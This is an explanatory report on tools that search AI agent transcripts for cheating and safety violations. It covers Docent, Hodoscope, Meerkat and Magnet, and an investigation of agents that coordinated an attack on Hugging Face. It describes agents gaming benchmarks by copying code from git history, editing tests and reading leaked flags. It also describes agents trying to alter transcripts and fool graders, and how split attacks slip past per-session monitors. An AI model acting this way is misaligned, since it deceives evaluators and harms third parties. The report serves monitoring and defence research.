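The reader model's answers also depend on the information it is given. By default, a reading includes the transcript but not the run's metadata. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed transcripts for cheating, it also gave its reader models information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug. That could help a reader model notice that an agent has copied the fix or solved a different problem from the one the benchmark was meant to pose.

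### Clustering failures until a category is useful

Evaluators often want to know why an agent fails and what to fix first. Transluce suggests a recursive procedure for this and gives an example prompt for finding decisive, actionable and prevalent failure modes in runs from GPT-5.1. An actionable failure mode is specific enough to give the model's developer a clear next step, and a prevalent one is common in the collection.

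A reader model identifies the key failures in each run, and another model call groups these into common categories. The coding agent then clusters the runs within each category again, repeating this until the categories are specific enough to act on but still common.

Suppose an agent failed in 200 runs, and the first round puts 80 of them under "did not check its work properly". A developer learns very little from this. A second round might split the 80 into 36 runs where the agent never ran the tests, 24 where it tested an old copy of the code, and 20 with various other problems. The 24 runs make up 12% of all failures and suggest a specific fix, making sure the test command uses the latest code. They don't need to be split further.

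Splitting failure categories to make them more actionable also makes each one less prevalent. If every category splits into five, 200 failures form groups of 40 on average after one round and 8 after two. The example prompt leaves the coding agent to decide how small a group can be and still count as prevalent.

Errors in the first round also carry over to later ones. A run in which the agent repeated a slow test until it ran out of time could belong under "poor checking" or "poor use of time". If the model puts half of such runs in each category, they will stay separate in later rounds, and the problem will look half as common as it is. An analyst could check for this by clustering the original descriptions again with a different prompt.

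Establishing whether a failure was decisive is harder. A reader model that sees only a failed run can identify what went wrong, but the run doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. An agent that skips the tests and then fails might also skip them when it succeeds. The documentation offers the procedure as a prompt to copy and includes no test of whether the failures identified this way were decisive. Comparing failed runs with successful runs of the same task is a better way to tell.

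### Why GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower on Terminal-Bench

Transluce made such a comparison on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, although both used the same scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

Transluce's prompt for this workflow first has the coding agent find tasks on which the newer model did worse on average. For each task, a reader model compares a failed run by the newer model with successful runs by the older one, summarizes the main failures, and judges whether avoiding them helped the older model succeed. If the older model made the same mistake and still succeeded, the mistake probably doesn't explain the newer model's failure.

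Comparing runs of the same task rules out differences in task difficulty, but a query that selects tasks where the score dropped will include some where the drop is only noise. If two identical models each attempt a task five times with a 50% chance of success per attempt, the second will score below the first 38% of the time. A reader model asked to explain such a drop may find a reason anyway.

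GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, according to a summary of the investigation on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*. The summary attributes GPT-5.1 Codex's lower score to these time-outs, not to worse performance. This is the main finding, and it doesn't depend on explanations of single tasks. According to the summary, the benchmark's system prompt never mentioned the time limit.

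The difference in time-outs is large enough to explain the lower score. If every run that timed out also failed, and both models solved 60% of the runs they finished, GPT-5 Codex would score 0.71 × 60% = 42.6% and GPT-5.1 Codex would score 0.51 × 60% = 30.6%. That 12-point gap is almost twice the real gap of 6.5 points, so GPT-5.1 Codex would have had to solve a larger share of the runs it finished than GPT-5 Codex did.

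But this doesn't prove that the newer model was equally capable. Agents tend to run out of time on hard tasks, and might have failed many of those even with more time. A model may also run out of time because it is stuck. Both models had the same prompt, so the missing information about the time limit can't be the whole explanation either, though it could have hurt the slower model more, because that model had more to gain from budgeting its time.

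Running both models again with much longer time limits would directly test whether time explains the gap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 took a similar approach, running tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that no longer affected the final scores. It reports fewer time-outs than version 3.0 and less measurement noise. This suggests that time limits had been distorting results, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to this particular gap.

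### Does the analyst need to know what to ask?

Zhong and colleagues, who built Hodoscope, and Dar, who built Taxi, object that a tool like Docent clusters only the answers to a question the analyst already has, so the clusters leave out behavior that nobody asks about. This is clearly true for narrow questions. For example, searching the InterCode runs for missing tools would not have revealed that GPT-4o sometimes began to write nonsense.

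Meng and colleagues did find it with a broader question. They wondered whether the agent ever got off track in its failed runs, so they asked Docent whether the agent had done anything completely irrelevant to the task. The search returned ten examples of the agent getting stuck and producing gibberish, including a message about "chestnut facts". They had suspected some kind of distraction, but their question did not describe this behavior.

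Gibberish is easy to recognize, however. The git log exploit described earlier is much harder to recognize, because looking at a project's history is a normal part of programming. The leaked flag in Cybench falls in between. Reading a configuration file is also ordinary, but finding the answer there makes the shortcut fairly obvious to a reader looking for one. These examples show that broad questions can lead to discoveries, but not how often, because Meng and colleagues don't report how many broad searches found nothing or how many problems the searches missed.

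NIST combines narrow and broad questions in one rubric. For each benchmark, the rubric lists known ways of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and adds an "other" category for anything else. The reader therefore has specific instructions for familiar exploits and can still flag unfamiliar ones. People checked every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST cautions that its tool may have missed some.

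Recursive clustering answers more of the objection. Every failed run has some reason for failing, so by asking "what went wrong?" the analyst can include all of them in the clusters without having to guess the reasons. This still leaves out runs that passed by cheating, but the analyst could include those by asking how the agent arrived at its answer in every run. Docent would then work much like Clio. Hodoscope's summaries also depend on an instruction, so the objection applies to some degree to every method that clusters summaries. It applies more to Docent only when the question is narrow. Taxi avoids the problem at this stage by clustering the text of the steps directly.

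Good questions often come from reading. Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions started from a blog post about agents that create a false impression of success, and the researchers reviewed individual sessions before choosing the two behaviors that Docent helped them measure.

Even with a well-chosen broad question, a reader model can miss unusual behavior if it processes only one run at a time, because a single run doesn't show what is normal for the collection. For example, checking a project's history looks harmless in any single transcript, but it deserves a closer look if one model does it in 40% of its runs and other models do it in 2%. Hodoscope finds such differences by comparing groups of runs.

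## Hodoscope, which compares groups of runs

Hodoscope is an open-source tool that shows which steps are unusually common in one group of runs compared with other groups. Zhong and colleagues built it at Carnegie Mellon University, based on the observation that exploits tend to be distinctive. A strong model may find a loophole that weaker models overlook, or a loophole may exist in only one of the benchmarks that a model attempts. Comparing models, or comparing one model's runs on different benchmarks, can therefore expose an exploit that nobody has described in advance. The tool directs a person to examples of distinctive behavior, and the person decides whether it is cheating.

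PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists a February 2026 release of the Hodoscope software, and the paper followed in April.

### From steps to a shared map

For each tool call and its result, a language model writes two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The prompt includes examples. For a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, a good summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". A summary that mentioned Django or the code on those lines would be bad, because rare nouns make steps from the same project cluster together. The model must also describe failed commands as failures.

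Zhong and colleagues adjusted this prompt on 19 hand-picked steps until steps with the same purpose in different projects had similar embeddings. None of the 19 steps involved cheating, so the prompt wasn't tuned to the exploits the tool later found. But generic summaries can hide an exploit whose only unusual feature is a file's name or contents. In the Cybench run from the previous section, the agent read a leaked flag from a configuration file. Hodoscope would probably summarize this step as "read a configuration file", which also describes many innocent steps.

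After embedding the summaries, Hodoscope uses t-SNE to place the steps of all groups on one map. A group with far more steps than the others would dominate the layout, so the tool first adds copies of steps from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It moves each copy slightly to avoid exact duplicates and discards the copies once the layout is finished.

### Density difference

The next stage estimates how densely each group's steps cover each point on the map. It replaces every step with a small bell-shaped hill and averages the hills within a group, a technique called kernel density estimation. The volume under each group's surface is 1, so the density reflects what share of the group's steps are near a point, not how many steps the group has. The density difference for group *g* at point *p* is

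$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the estimated density of group *g* and *K* is the number of groups. In words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the other groups.

Suppose models A, B and C have densities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 at one point on the map. The difference for A is 0.30 − (0.05 + 0.01)/2 = 0.27. For B it is 0.05 − (0.30 + 0.01)/2 = −0.105, and for C it is −0.165. The analyst looks at one group at a time, and Hodoscope colors the map red where that group's difference is positive and blue where it is negative. This point would be red for A and blue for B and C.

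If B also had a density of 0.30, the difference for A would fall to 0.145, and if all three models had the same density, it would be zero. Sharing an exploit with a few other models reduces the difference less when there are many groups. Among 15 models, if four others used an exploit as often as A and the remaining ten never did, the difference for A would still be 0.30 − (4 × 0.30)/14 = 0.21.

The size of a difference between groups is harder to interpret than its sign. t-SNE doesn't preserve areas, so the density of a clump depends partly on how tightly the map packs its points. This affects all groups at the same spot, so it changes the size of the difference more than the sign.

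Group size can also matter, through the width of the hills:

$$h=1.06\cdot\min(\sigma_x,\sigma_y)\cdot n^{-1/5}$$

Here *n* is the number of steps in the group, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure their spread across the map. A group with 3.8 times as many steps as another, the ratio in one of the tests below, gets hills about 23% narrower if the spread is the same. At the center of a very tight clump, the larger group's density would be about 1.7 times as high even if both groups had the same share of their steps there. Some red areas could therefore be artifacts. Zhong and colleagues present the map as a guide for a reviewer's attention, not as a statistical test. They also report that, judging by eye, the prominent clusters stayed prominent at other reasonable widths.

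### Choosing which steps to read

A reviewer can click on points in the red areas and read the steps behind them. For people who prefer a list, Hodoscope also ranks a group's steps. It repeatedly picks the step *i* with the highest

$$\text{score}(i)=w_i\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance on the map from the step to the nearest one already picked. The weight $w_i$ comes from the density difference at the step's position. It lies between 0.1 and 1 if the difference is positive and between 0 and 0.1 if it is negative. The tool chooses the first step by weight alone, since there is nothing yet to measure a distance from.

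For example, a step in the reddest clump might have a weight of 1 but be only 0.2 away from a step the reviewer has already seen, so it scores 0.2. Another step in a paler area, with a weight of 0.5 and a distance of 1.5, scores 0.75, so it comes next. This scoring keeps the list from showing dozens of near-copies of the same behavior.

### Three benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three collections totaling more than 63,000 steps. The last column counts the steps that match a fixed rule for clear cases of cheating. They later used these steps to measure how quickly a reviewer would find one.

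| Benchmark | Group of interest | Comparison | Clear cases in the group of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5, 940 steps | 14 other models, 17,563 steps | 163 (17.3%) |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks, 26,375 steps | GPT-5 on the original tasks, 6,966 steps | 297 (1.1%) |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1, 4,006 steps | o3, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek, 7,853 steps | 132 (3.3%) |

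ImpossibleBench changes coding tasks so that an agent can pass the tests only by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. On the map, the impossible tasks had several clusters that the original tasks lacked. In one, GPT-5 had changed what the tests expected. In others, it had added special cases, or variables that tracked earlier calls, so that the code could satisfy contradictory tests. This investigation required reading only 12 steps, though that was more than the other two required.

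The original SWE-bench evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated software environments whose project history included the future fix. The "git log" commands that exploited this made up only 79 of the model's 4,006 steps, but they formed a visible cluster.

Both problems were already known. Two of Hodoscope's three authors had helped create ImpossibleBench, and the SWE-bench exploit was public. Zhong and colleagues describe the rediscoveries as blind but give no details of the blinding. The Commit0 result is better evidence, because nobody had reported a problem there.

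### The discovery on Commit0

Commit0 gives an agent a Python library with most of the code removed and asks the agent to write it again. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a cluster of commands that inspect a project's history. The researchers opened some of these steps and saw that the agent had found the original code in earlier versions and copied it. The benchmark had removed the code from the current version of each library but left it in the history.

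The runs came from OpenHands, which compares models on several software benchmarks. As Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, explains, the repair was to download each library without its earlier versions. OpenHands then reran the benchmark and published scores and runtimes for five models:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Tasks solved, if there are 16 | Runtime before and after |
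|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 8, then 3 | 376 s, then 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4, then 2 | 826 s, then 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 10, then 8 | 838 s, then 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 5, then 3 | 1,411 s, then 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 3, then 1 | 2,314 s, then 2,921 s |

All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) uses Commit0-Lite, a version of the benchmark with 16 libraries, and warns that one run on each leaves wide confidence intervals. The OpenHands scores therefore almost certainly come from 16 tasks with one attempt each. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks, and each of the other models lost two.

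Scores can drop by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of eight tasks and always gets the same result on the other eight, it would solve at least two fewer tasks on a second run 23% of the time, and at least five fewer 1% of the time. The drop for MiniMax-M2.5 is therefore unlikely to be chance. Its runtime also nearly quadrupled, which makes sense if it had been copying code and now had to write it. The transcripts show the copying directly.

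The four smaller drops are much weaker evidence, though Neubig takes them to suggest that those models also used the history to some degree. The table shows only five of the 15 models compared on Commit0, and neither account explains why. If these are the ones that did worse the second time, chance could produce about three drops of two or more tasks among the 14 models other than MiniMax-M2.5. DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner also finished faster after the repair, rather than slower. Checking which of each model's successful runs had copied code from the history would be more informative than comparing the scores.

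The vulnerability is real regardless of these drops. Using Hodoscope, the researchers found it after less than ten minutes of reading, in a benchmark that people were using to rank models. But the exploit was familiar from SWE-bench, which probably made the cluster easier to recognize, so the case doesn't show how well a reviewer would recognize an unfamiliar kind of exploit.

### How soon a reviewer reaches a confirmed case

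Zhong and colleagues also measured the position of the first clear case in the ranked list. They repeated each test ten times, each time with a random half of the steps and a new map. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across these repetitions.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without group comparison | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
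| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With weaker models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

The full method reaches a clear case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. The ratio is smallest on Commit0, where more than one step in six is a clear case, so random reading also finds one quickly. With the method, a reviewer reads about 5 fewer steps on Commit0, 87 fewer on ImpossibleBench and 26 fewer on SWE-bench before reaching a clear case.

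Group comparison is the central idea of Hodoscope, but removing it clearly hurt results on only one of the three benchmarks. Without it, the tool favors whatever the group does most often, while still spreading out its picks. This version found a clear case just as quickly on Commit0 and took one more step on average on SWE-bench. This is probably because the summaries of history commands are nearly identical and form dense clumps that stand out even within one model. On ImpossibleBench, the average rank rose from 4 to 62, but it varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 72), so the tool would sometimes have done well there too without group comparison.

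Removing the summaries also made a clear difference on only one benchmark, this time SWE-bench, where searching with embeddings of each step's raw text was about as slow as reading at random. On the other two benchmarks, the rank rose by only a few steps, with standard deviations almost as large as the new ranks. The later section on surface features explains why summaries change the clusters.

Using weaker models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini for the summaries and an older OpenAI model for the embeddings) made little difference. On ImpossibleBench, a clear case appeared sooner with the weaker models, at rank 2 instead of 4. These differences are too small to read much into, but the result suggests that the method doesn't need an expensive summarizer.

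Zhong and colleagues tested HDBSCAN as an outlier detector by clustering the comparison groups and ranking the target group's steps by how poorly they fit those clusters. They chose the minimum cluster size for each benchmark using the known answers, which an analyst couldn't do. HDBSCAN still did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, and worse than random on SWE-bench. The method finds steps that the other groups lack, but it doesn't distinguish one-off oddities from behavior the target group repeats. The researchers didn't test the more common use of HDBSCAN, in which analysts form clusters and then read a few examples from each.

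### What the ranks leave out

The rules for clear cases are narrow, and two of them depend on what Hodoscope had already found. The iQuest rule counts any "git log" or "git show" command as misbehavior, even a harmless look at the history. Zhong and colleagues say that Hodoscope surfaced this class of actions and that they then matched it to the known problem. The Commit0 rule likewise covers the history commands that Hodoscope had revealed. Tests based on these two rules can show how quickly the ranking reaches a behavior that is visible on the map, but they don't penalize Hodoscope for exploits it missed.

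The ImpossibleBench rule is more independent. It counts edits to test files, and the researchers didn't need Hodoscope to know that these edits are hacks, since the tasks have no honest solution. The group comparison also helped most on ImpossibleBench, so the best evidence for the central idea comes from the test with the soundest rule. However, the 19 steps used to adjust the prompt also came from ImpossibleBench.

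A rank is also a fair measure only if the reviewer recognizes a clear case on sight. An edited test is easy to recognize, but a single "git log" command is not. Because the list avoids near-copies, its first 20 steps contained an average of only 1.2 clear cases on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. A reviewer who dismissed the first one might not see another for some time. The text a reviewer would read before the first clear case amounts to less than 5% of one average transcript, but this figure is misleading because the reviewer may also have to read what came before and after a suspicious step to judge it.

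The map makes recognition easier because it shows that one model has a cluster of history commands that other models lack. In the tool's documentation, Zhong and colleagues recommend the map over the ranked list for exploring a collection, but they measured only the list. The evidence for the map is the three case studies, in which they acted as the reviewers. A test with outside reviewers, using some collections with a hidden exploit and some without, would show whether the map helps other people find exploits and how much time they spend on harmless differences.

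### Reader models and discovered examples

Part of the case for Hodoscope is the claim that reader models miss unfamiliar exploits. In the "git log" check from the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 classified the command as routine until it had a description of the exploit. But it was given only that one command from an iQuest run, not the later steps where the agent copied the fix. A person might also have missed the exploit from the command alone, so the missing context could explain the failure just as well as unfamiliarity.

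*BenchShield* (2026) reports a larger test, in which a language model judged whether runs from 26 tasks were reward hacking, based on each run's task description, transcript and outcome. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than flipping a coin. It missed 65% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. *BenchShield* concludes that a transcript alone often doesn't contain enough information, because a reader may also need to know how the grader works and whether the attempted exploit affected the score. If so, better summaries or maps of transcripts would not fully solve the problem.

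On ImpossibleBench, reader models did much better. Zhong and colleagues asked four models to rate how suspicious each run was. They instructed the models to look for cheating and told them that changing tests was never acceptable. They then added six examples of reward hacking, picked from Hodoscope's clusters in under ten minutes. AUC in the table below is the chance that a model rates a random hacking run as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is based on a threshold at which 5% of honest runs cause a false alarm.

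| Reader model | AUC without and with examples | Share of hacking runs caught, without and with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619, 0.684 | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679, 0.712 | 36.3%, 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905, 0.907 | 70.6%, 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967, 0.926 | 86.0%, 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker models and hurt the strongest one considerably. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the strongest model already understood these exploits and that the examples narrowed its attention to them, even though the prompt described the list as incomplete. They tried only one set of six examples, so other examples might have had a different effect. Still, an evaluator who uses a recent model to read runs should test a prompt that includes discovered examples before relying on it.

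This experiment also provides little evidence about exploits that are unknown to the reader model, because the original prompt already named the main one, changing tests. The "git log" check is closer to Hodoscope's intended use, and a description of the exploit did help there, but only in one case. A fairer test of whether Hodoscope's discoveries improve monitoring would repeat that check on many complete runs, first with a general prompt and then with a description from Hodoscope.

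### Cost

Summarizing the steps is the most expensive part, since it takes one model call per step. Summarizing 11,855 steps from the SWE-bench collection, with an average of 11,000 characters each, cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per step. At the same price per character, the hypothetical evaluation with 1,000 runs and 13 million tokens would cost about $14, assuming four characters per token. An analyst only has to summarize the steps once, and can then group them by model, task or score.

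### Behavior that does not stand out

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and the choice of groups determines what it can find. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied from the history equally often, the density difference would have been near zero for each. Comparing runs on Commit0 with the same models' runs on another benchmark might still have revealed the copying, but only if the analyst had thought of that comparison and the other benchmark lacked the same flaw.

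Hodoscope may also miss very rare behavior, because something an agent does in only one run may not form a cluster. On SWE-bench, a cluster of 79 steps out of 4,006 was large enough to find. The three tests don't show how rare a behavior can be before Hodoscope misses it, because clear cases made up at least 1% of the steps in each.

Most differences between models are also harmless. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten coding agents and found their habits distinctive enough to identify them. A map that compares such agents will have red areas whether or not any agent has cheated, and a reviewer has to work out which areas matter. Comparing the same model under two conditions, as on ImpossibleBench, avoids differences in habit between models, but the tasks may still call for different behavior.

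Hodoscope summarizes each step separately, so it can also miss misbehavior that consists of ordinary steps. For example, an agent might read a customer list in one step and send an email containing the list in another. If reading customer lists and sending emails are both common in the comparison group, neither step has to appear in a red area, even though together they are a violation.

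## Meerkat, which looks for violations spread over several runs

Hodoscope can miss misbehavior that consists of several ordinary steps. If those steps are spread over different runs, a person who reads any one transcript in full can miss it too. Meerkat looks for such violations in large collections of runs, where they may be rare. It groups similar runs into clusters. A search agent, which is a language model that chooses what to read next, then investigates the clusters that look promising. The analyst describes the violation in plain language and doesn't have to supply an example.

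Meerkat comes from the paper *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. The oracore.dev article *Meerkat hunts safety bugs across agent traces*, which summarizes the paper's abstract, lists three weaknesses of existing methods. A judge that reads one run at a time misses patterns across runs, an agent that searches the whole collection without guidance can't cover all of it, and a monitor built for a known violation fails when the behavior changes.

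### Three harmless runs

Suppose that a company's coding agents complete three tasks on the same web shop:

| Run | Task | What the agent did | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up the tests | Added a setting that skips the password check | Only the test server turns it on |
| 2 | Let support staff preview new designs | Made all settings adjustable through the web address | The settings mentioned in the task control colors and layout |
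| 3 | Reduce storage costs | Stopped logging visits that use test settings | Those logs contain only automated tests |

A reviewer could reasonably approve each change on its own. But together, the three changes let anyone who adds the right setting to the web address log in as any customer, and the shop keeps no record of the visit. The transcripts don't show whether anyone planned this. Three agents could have created the security hole by accident, so an investigator would still have to look for a sign of intent, such as a note one agent left for another.

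Repetition can also reveal a violation that no single run shows. In the keyword case that Anthropic found with Clio, each request was acceptable on its own, and the only sign of coordination was how many accounts made the same request.

These two situations need different clusters. A repeated exploit involves the same behavior in different projects, so it helps to leave project names out of the summaries, as Hodoscope does. The three runs in the table involve different behaviors in the same project. Without the project's name, their summaries might be "added a test setting", "changed how settings are read" and "reduced logging", and they would probably end up in three clusters. An evaluator who wants to catch both would have to cluster the collection twice. How well Meerkat handles either situation depends on how it represents runs, which the summary by oracore.dev doesn't describe.

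### How clusters can guide a search

A model can't read all the runs together. The hypothetical evaluation with 1,000 runs has about 13 million tokens, and there are 166 million ways to choose three runs from it. If we divide the runs into 50 clusters of 20, only 57,000 of those combinations have all three runs in the same cluster. Each cluster has about 260,000 tokens, which some current models can read in one prompt.

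This works only if the three runs share a cluster. If the clusters were unrelated to the violation, the chance of that would be about 1 in 2,900. So the clustering has to group the three runs before the search agent starts, or the agent has to find another connection between them. For example, after reading run 1, the agent could search all transcripts for the name of the new setting, but it would miss run 2 if that run never mentions it.

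Now suppose that 8 of the 1,000 runs use the same exploit, that all 8 are in one cluster, and that the agent recognizes the exploit when it reads one of them. If the agent reads two random runs from every cluster, 100 in total, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one case. If it reads 100 runs chosen at random from the whole collection, the chance is 57%, so the clusters barely help it find a first case.

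The clusters help once the agent has found the first case. It can then read the other 18 runs in that cluster and will have found all eight cases after 118 runs in total. Reading in random order would take about 890 runs on average. If the eight cases were in eight different clusters, the clusters would not help the agent at either stage.

It is also hard to decide when to stop searching. With the same numbers, an agent that reads two runs from every cluster has a 35% chance of missing the exploit, so it can't safely stop just because it found nothing. Meerkat searches adaptively, putting more effort where the evidence looks suspicious. That should help with exploits that leave a visible trace. It could hurt in the web shop example, because none of the three runs looks suspicious and the search may move on to another cluster. To catch that exploit, an agent would have to read several runs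 from a cluster together before deciding that the cluster is harmless.

### Cheating on public benchmarks

The abstract reports that Meerkat detected significantly more violations than the baseline monitors in experiments on misuse, misalignment and task gaming. It gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the clusters. The most useful comparison would run the same search agent on the same budget with and without the clusters.

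According to oracore.dev, Meerkat also found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking on Cybench as previous audits had. One would expect this if clusters mainly help an agent find more cases like one it already has. But Meerkat would also have reported more examples if it used a looser definition of reward hacking or raised more false alarms than the earlier audits.

The Cybench result also provides little evidence about violations spread over several runs, because reward hacking on this benchmark can be visible in a single transcript. Docent's users, for example, found an agent reading a leaked flag in one transcript. Meerkat may have found more cases because it searched more thoroughly.

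The other finding is "widespread developer cheating" on a leading agent benchmark. This seems to mean that the people who built the agents cheated, rather than the agents themselves. If so, comparing runs could make the cheating much easier to detect. A hint for one task in a developer's instructions might look like ordinary advice, but hints that match the hidden answers to 50 tasks would be hard to explain innocently. The summary leaves out the benchmark's name and how the developers cheated, so it's unclear whether Meerkat had to compare several runs to find the cheating.

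### Pooling evidence from one user

In a separate experiment, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measures how much a judge misses by reading one session at a time. It studies users who split a forbidden goal into innocent-looking requests and make each one in a new session. It tests three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios include ordinary chats and failed attack attempts.

All three detectors used the same language model and the same expert-written list of attack components. They differed in how they combined a user's sessions:

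| Detector | How it uses the sessions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compression | Judges the user's 20 messages that most resemble known attack components | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | Lists the components found in each session, then combines the lists | about 95.5% | 75.0% |

Precision is the share of flagged scenarios that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flagged. Magnet's precision follows from its recall and its reported F1 score of 84.0%, which combines the two measures.

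Magnet represents each session as a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every component that the assistant actually produced. It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to fake. It then combines the rows with a logical OR,

$$V=v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_n$$

so an entry in *V* is 1 if the component appeared in any session. For the web shop, the components could be a way past the password check, a way to change settings from outside, and a way to avoid the logs. The three runs would give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which combine to (1, 1, 1). Magnet flags a user whose combined row contains a large enough fraction of the components of any listed attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the row, and neither do repeated ones.

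The percentages in the table exactly fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If those are the sizes, the per-session detector caught 75 attacks, compression caught 121 and Magnet caught 126, each with three to seven false alarms. Looking across sessions therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Magnet's five extra detections over compression could easily be chance.

Isak and Dressman also tried to hide attacks from the detectors. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of them, although the introduction to *Magnet* says this weakens the compression detector. Flooding the history with copies of one session worked better. With up to 15 copies, compression caught between 59% and 71% of attacks, but with 20 or more it caught only 43% or 44%. This is probably because 20 copies of one high-scoring message can fill all 20 places. Magnet stayed between 62%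 and 73%. A search agent that samples a few runs from every cluster would be similarly protected, since near-identical runs would mostly fall into one cluster.

The experiment favors Magnet in some ways. It covers only two kinds of attack, and experts had divided both into components in advance. Magnet can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed. It also needs a record of which sessions belong to the same user, so an attacker with several accounts could avoid detection.

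Most benchmark runs have no user, so an evaluator could group them by cluster instead. This only works if the cluster contains the right runs. A more direct connection between runs, where one exists, is probably a better starting point. For example, an evaluator could pool all runs that changed the same software project, which would put the three web shop runs together without any embeddings.

### Analyzing the Hugging Face incident records

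During a cybersecurity evaluation, some 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board. In July 2026, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed the records for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, and describe their methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

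The investigators could follow work from one agent to another through the message board, because each message appears in the transcripts of both the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. In nine of 30 randomly sampled runs, the agent had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Clustering similar messages could have shown what the agents talked about, but not who had assigned work to whom.

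Exact matches also helped connect the two companies' records. OpenAI reports that its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

#### Which transcripts to read

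The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI then did a larger check and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

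OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It had selected them by searching for the folder that held the message board and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This simpler search could also find agents that had only answered a question or passed on a file. When the investigators repeated their check on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact tool call and six more to an agent in the set.

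Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is slightly too strong, because one failure in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a share of about 95%. But the new set was clearly far more complete than the old one, and other evaluators could copy the check whenever they have a second record of the same events.

#### Sorting the messages

The message board had 1.2 million entries, but 87% of them were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators used text patterns to recognize the fragments and reassemble the files. This left 5,855 files and about 71,000 other messages that the patterns could sort. File sharing makes up over 90% of the sorted entries if every fragment is counted, but about 8% if each file is counted once. Almost 82,000 entries remained unsorted, although most looked like more fragments.

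Many messages made little sense on their own, so the investigators returned to the transcripts for context. A language model picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read and summarized what they meant at that point. An analysis agent then started from the investigators' rough notes and developed a taxonomy of 56 types of work, and another model assigned each message to a type. The investigators later merged the types into broader categories. They combined two of these categories, attempts to alter transcripts and attempts to fool the program that scored the test, because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart.

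The investigators also needed to know the order of events across different runs, but the transcripts didn't record the time of each step. They estimated these times from moments when an agent saw the current time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off.

#### Searching for behaviors

The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different behavior, such as participation in the attack or attempts to warn a human. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated entries along with a random selection and wrote reports. The count of about 700 attackers comes from the model's labels in one of these searches.

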